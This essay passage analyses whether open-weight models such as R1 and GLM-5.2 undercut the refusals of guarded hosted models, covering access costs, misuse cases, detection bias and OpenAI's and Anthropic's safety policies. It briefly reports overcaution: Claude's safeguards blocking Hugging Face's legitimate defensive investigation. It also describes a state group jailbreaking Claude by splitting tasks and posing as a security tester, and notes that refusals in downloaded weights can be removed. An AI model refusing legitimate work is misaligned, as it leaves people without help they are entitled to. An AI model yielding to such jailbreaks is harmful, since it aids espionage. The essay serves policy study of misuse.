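The balance changes as open-weight models improve. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the overall ability of an OpenAI model from six months earlier and the hacking ability of an Anthropic model from four months earlier. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the milestones toward a working attack, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

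But CAISI ran this comparison with the American models' service filters off, to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the filters on. For someone blocked by the filters, a model half as capable could be more useful if it cooperates, as GLM-5.2 did on these tasks.

### The people whom refusals would stop could get it and run it

People could use the full R1 in four ways, which differed greatly in cost, privacy and the skill required. The smaller distilled models could run on a home computer, but they were less capable.

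| Way of using R1 | Cost | Skill needed | Who could trace the user | Safeguards in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or API | Free, or cents per answer | Almost none for the app | DeepSeek | R1's refusals and DeepSeek's filter |
| Another company's hosted copy | A small charge per use | Little | The host, through the account and payment | R1's refusals and any filter the host added |
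| The weights on rented machines | Probably tens of dollars an hour | Setting up a server | The cloud company, though it would not normally read the prompts | R1's refusals, which the user could remove |
| The weights on one's own machines | Thousands of dollars for a slow setup, far more for a fast one | Setting up a server and buying suitable hardware | Hardly anyone | R1's refusals, which the user could remove |

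DeepSeek's own service was the easiest route. Its release note listed a price of $2.19 per million output tokens, so even an answer with 12,000 tokens of reasoning cost less than three cents. But this route also kept the most protection. If DeepSeek's figures for plain questions are right, someone who switched to its app after o1 refused them would have found it about as strict on average.

Copies of R1 hosted by other companies fit the argument better. A commenter on Cisco's post was puzzled that Nvidia and Amazon had started to offer R1 despite such test results. Customers of these hosts needed an account and a means of payment but no special hardware, and they avoided DeepSeek's filter. A host could add its own filter, keep logs and ban people, so someone who wanted to misuse R1 would look for the host that did the least of this.

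Running the weights privately required more resources. R1's parameters occupy about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and running the model takes additional memory. An H200, one of the Nvidia chips that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, holds 141 gigabytes, so a typical machine would have eight of them. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, the machine would cost $24 an hour, which a criminal group and many individuals could afford. Buying one would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

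A cheaper server with a lot of ordinary memory could also hold the model but would run it slowly. At seven tokens a second, for example, 12,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost half an hour. A patient person with one question could accept that wait, but it would seriously hinder an attack that needed hundreds of steps.

Skill was probably a bigger obstacle than money. When CAISI ran GLM-5.2 itself, it reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. A beginner might skip that check and get worse answers without knowing why.

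Refusals most easily stop the people with the least skill and patience, who were also the least likely to run R1 privately. Skilled people could run it without much trouble, but many of them could also have jailbroken a guarded model. Unskilled people could, however, use hosted copies without strong filters, so the premise was largely true for anyone who knew that such copies existed and did not mind leaving a record with the host.

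Amodei made a related point in the ChinaTalk interview, although he was talking about business. He said that any model "has to be served on a cloud" and that the availability of weights was mostly a red herring in commercial competition. For very large models, this means that cloud companies could still notice misuse. This safeguard is weaker than OpenAI's or Anthropic's control of their own models, because it depends on many companies being careful and doesn't cover people who run the model on their own machines.

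### They would have switched to it

Someone with access to R1 could still have stayed with a guarded model. Two disclosures by Anthropic show that some people misused Claude after R1 and other open-weight models became available.

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing defences. A group like that could surely have run R1 on its own machines, where Anthropic would never have seen the activity. It presumably chose Claude because Claude was better at long hacking tasks, which fits the performance gap in CAISI's tests.

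In the second disclosure, in 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News. CBS News reported that the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It also noted that Anthropic could find this misuse partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

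Both cases count against the idea that misusers in general moved to unguarded models. But they are weaker evidence about this premise than they seem, because it concerns people whom refusals stopped. The attackers in the espionage campaign got the help they wanted, so they had no reason to switch to another model. These cases show that misusers sometimes got past Claude's safeguards, which is a different reason to think refusals prevent less than one might hope.

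In February 2025, the security company Check Point reported that criminals were sharing ways to get malicious material from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, and that some used them alongside ChatGPT. If they used several models together, R1 was only partly a substitute for guarded models. In 2026, Axios described Russian-language forum discussions about GLM-5.2, which suggest a similar interest in later Chinese models. Forum posts show which models people discuss, but not how many of those people had first been refused elsewhere or whether the new model helped them more.

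### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Comparing the number of published misuse cases for Claude and DeepSeek would be misleading, because investigators find misuse of the two in different ways. Anthropic can search its logs for suspicious requests. When someone runs R1 on their own computer, no company has a record of the requests, and the resulting malware or phishing email doesn't identify the model that wrote it.

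Suppose 1,000 people misuse language models in a year, 200 of them on hosted models and 800 on private copies of open-weight models. The providers catch 30% of the people on hosted models, or 60. The police and security researchers learn of only 1% of the people with private copies, or eight, perhaps from a seized computer or a boast. Hosted models then account for 60 of the 68 cases on the public record, or 88%, although 80% of the misusers ran open-weight models.

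The distortion could be smaller or larger than in this example, and nobody can correct for it without knowing how often each kind of misuse is caught. Companies also choose what to announce. Anthropic gains some credit for catching spies, but it may embarrass itself by admitting they used its product. DeepSeek can see misuse of its own service, but outsiders depend on it to report what it finds. Neither company sees what people do with R1 on other machines.

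A few kinds of evidence would be less biased. Investigators could examine the computers of people arrested for other reasons and record which models they had used. Researchers could interview former criminals. They could also follow people after a guarded model refused their requests on a milder subject, and record which model, if any, they used next. This last method would measure switching most directly, though people who want help with a minor forbidden task may behave differently from people planning an attack.

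In the clearest documented switch, Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model to defend itself. According to CBS News, the safeguards on advanced Claude models had mistaken its investigation for an attempted attack. This fits the premise, because refusals turned people away from a better model and they finished the job with another. But Hugging Face's staff work with open-weight models every day and had an emergency to deal with. Someone without that experience or urgency who asks about poisons and gets a refusal may just give up.

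Switching would also make misuse harder for others to detect. Anthropic could ban and report the people it caught because they had used Claude. If its refusals had driven them to private copies, it would have learned nothing. So even if refusals prevent little, guarding a hosted model is not necessarily pointless, because the provider's logs can be valuable when refusals fail.

### From weaker protection to no protection

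The evidence does not support the strong conclusion that R1 was a refusal-free substitute for guarded models in early 2025. R1 refused many plain requests, running it privately took skill, and at least one well-resourced group still preferred Claude. Soon afterwards, R1 was also much weaker at hacking than the best American models. A moderate shortfall on each of these points would be enough for guarded models' refusals to keep stopping most of the people they had stopped before.

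The weak conclusion is much easier to defend. Some people who could not have got a good answer from a guarded model, or from Llama, could presumably get one from R1 through a third-party host. Their number is unknown, and only those people should count against R1. Suppose 20% of people refused by guarded models could already get adequate help from Llama and similar models, and R1 raised this to 30%. Refusals would then stop 70% of them instead of 80%. A comparison with a world without open-weight models would attribute a loss of 30 points to R1, when it caused only ten.

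Whether R1 could replace a guarded model also depends on the task. It may have been an adequate replacement for writing persuasive phishing emails, since these are short and R1 wrote them readily in tests, but it was a poor one for attacking a well-defended network.

### How safety frameworks use the argument

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies that take other developers' releases into account when deciding how much protection their own models need. Neither company's clause mentions R1, but both are based on the idea that safeguards achieve less when other developers don't use them.

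The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases safeguards on what a model can do. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in an area OpenAI tracks, such as biology, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that such a model has been released. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

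R1 would not have met the condition in biology, because OpenAI rated even o3, a stronger model, below High. The clause would matter for a later open-weight model that reached High.

The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer would be very easy to meet against a model like R1. A hosted model that answered 80% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak would still do better than R1-0528, which answered 94%. The condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully is stricter, and to meet it OpenAI would need good evidence for all four premises of the argument.

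The factors OpenAI lists for its internal safety group's ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient also include the baseline risk from other developers' models and public evidence about how those models are protected. The framework does not repeat the requirement of a public acknowledgement for these decisions. OpenAI could therefore give some weight to the substitution argument without formally lowering its requirements.

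OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, put the clause more bluntly, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. The clause may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new framework was on the way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement and applied the framework to require stronger safeguards for the company's new model, the first that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity.

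Anthropic's policy has changed more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

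The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also sets rules for a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must compare its models and protections with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

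Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be financially independent of the company, must both approve the report if the argument plays a major role in the decision. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this approval as necessary whenever the decision rests partly on marginal risk. Version 3.4 is worded more narrowly, so Anthropic judges when an argument is important enough to need approval.

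These rules do not let Anthropic drop its protections against biological weapons just because a model like R1 exists. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current safeguards, including its filters, and it lists this among the things it expects to do whatever its competitors do. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks and had compared it with the results of its programmes that reward outsiders for breaking its biological weapons filters. This work suggests that Anthropic did not consider the filters pointless, although legal liability and reputation are also reasons to keep them.

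According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the third version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered by listing costly safety measures Anthropic had taken, including very aggressive filtering of biology requests. Both can be right, since Calvin was talking about Anthropic's promises and Amodei about what it has done.

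*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity, argues that the change is smaller than it looks because earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a fair point about the wording, but a company faces more resistance when it has to rewrite its policy in public than when it can invoke a procedure the policy already contains.

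The reasoning behind both clauses becomes dangerous if every company uses it. Suppose ten companies offer models of similar ability and nine have weak safeguards. The tenth can correctly say that weakening its own would add little risk. But each of the other nine could say the same, and together they have created the situation that all ten treat as given. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer slows this decline but doesn't rule it out, because that developer could lower its safeguards again. Anthropic also tries to encourage stronger safeguards by promising to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost.

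Most public statements about open weights stop short of the strong conclusion. In a letter of July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News reported that the companies admitted "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei replied that he doubted open weights would make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, called the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. He was describing safeguards on downloaded models, and did not address how many people would download one after a hosted model refused them.

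Amodei's case for hosted models depends on that number too. In the ChinaTalk interview, he suggested that American companies could sell China access to powerful models for drug development and energy while blocking requests about weapons. Blocking those requests would achieve something only while no comparable model was available to download, which is why he put so much emphasis on keeping a lead. A company that wanted to use OpenAI's clause would also need the number. To show that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the risk, it would have to estimate how many people its refusals currently stop for good, but it has no record of who switches to a private copy.
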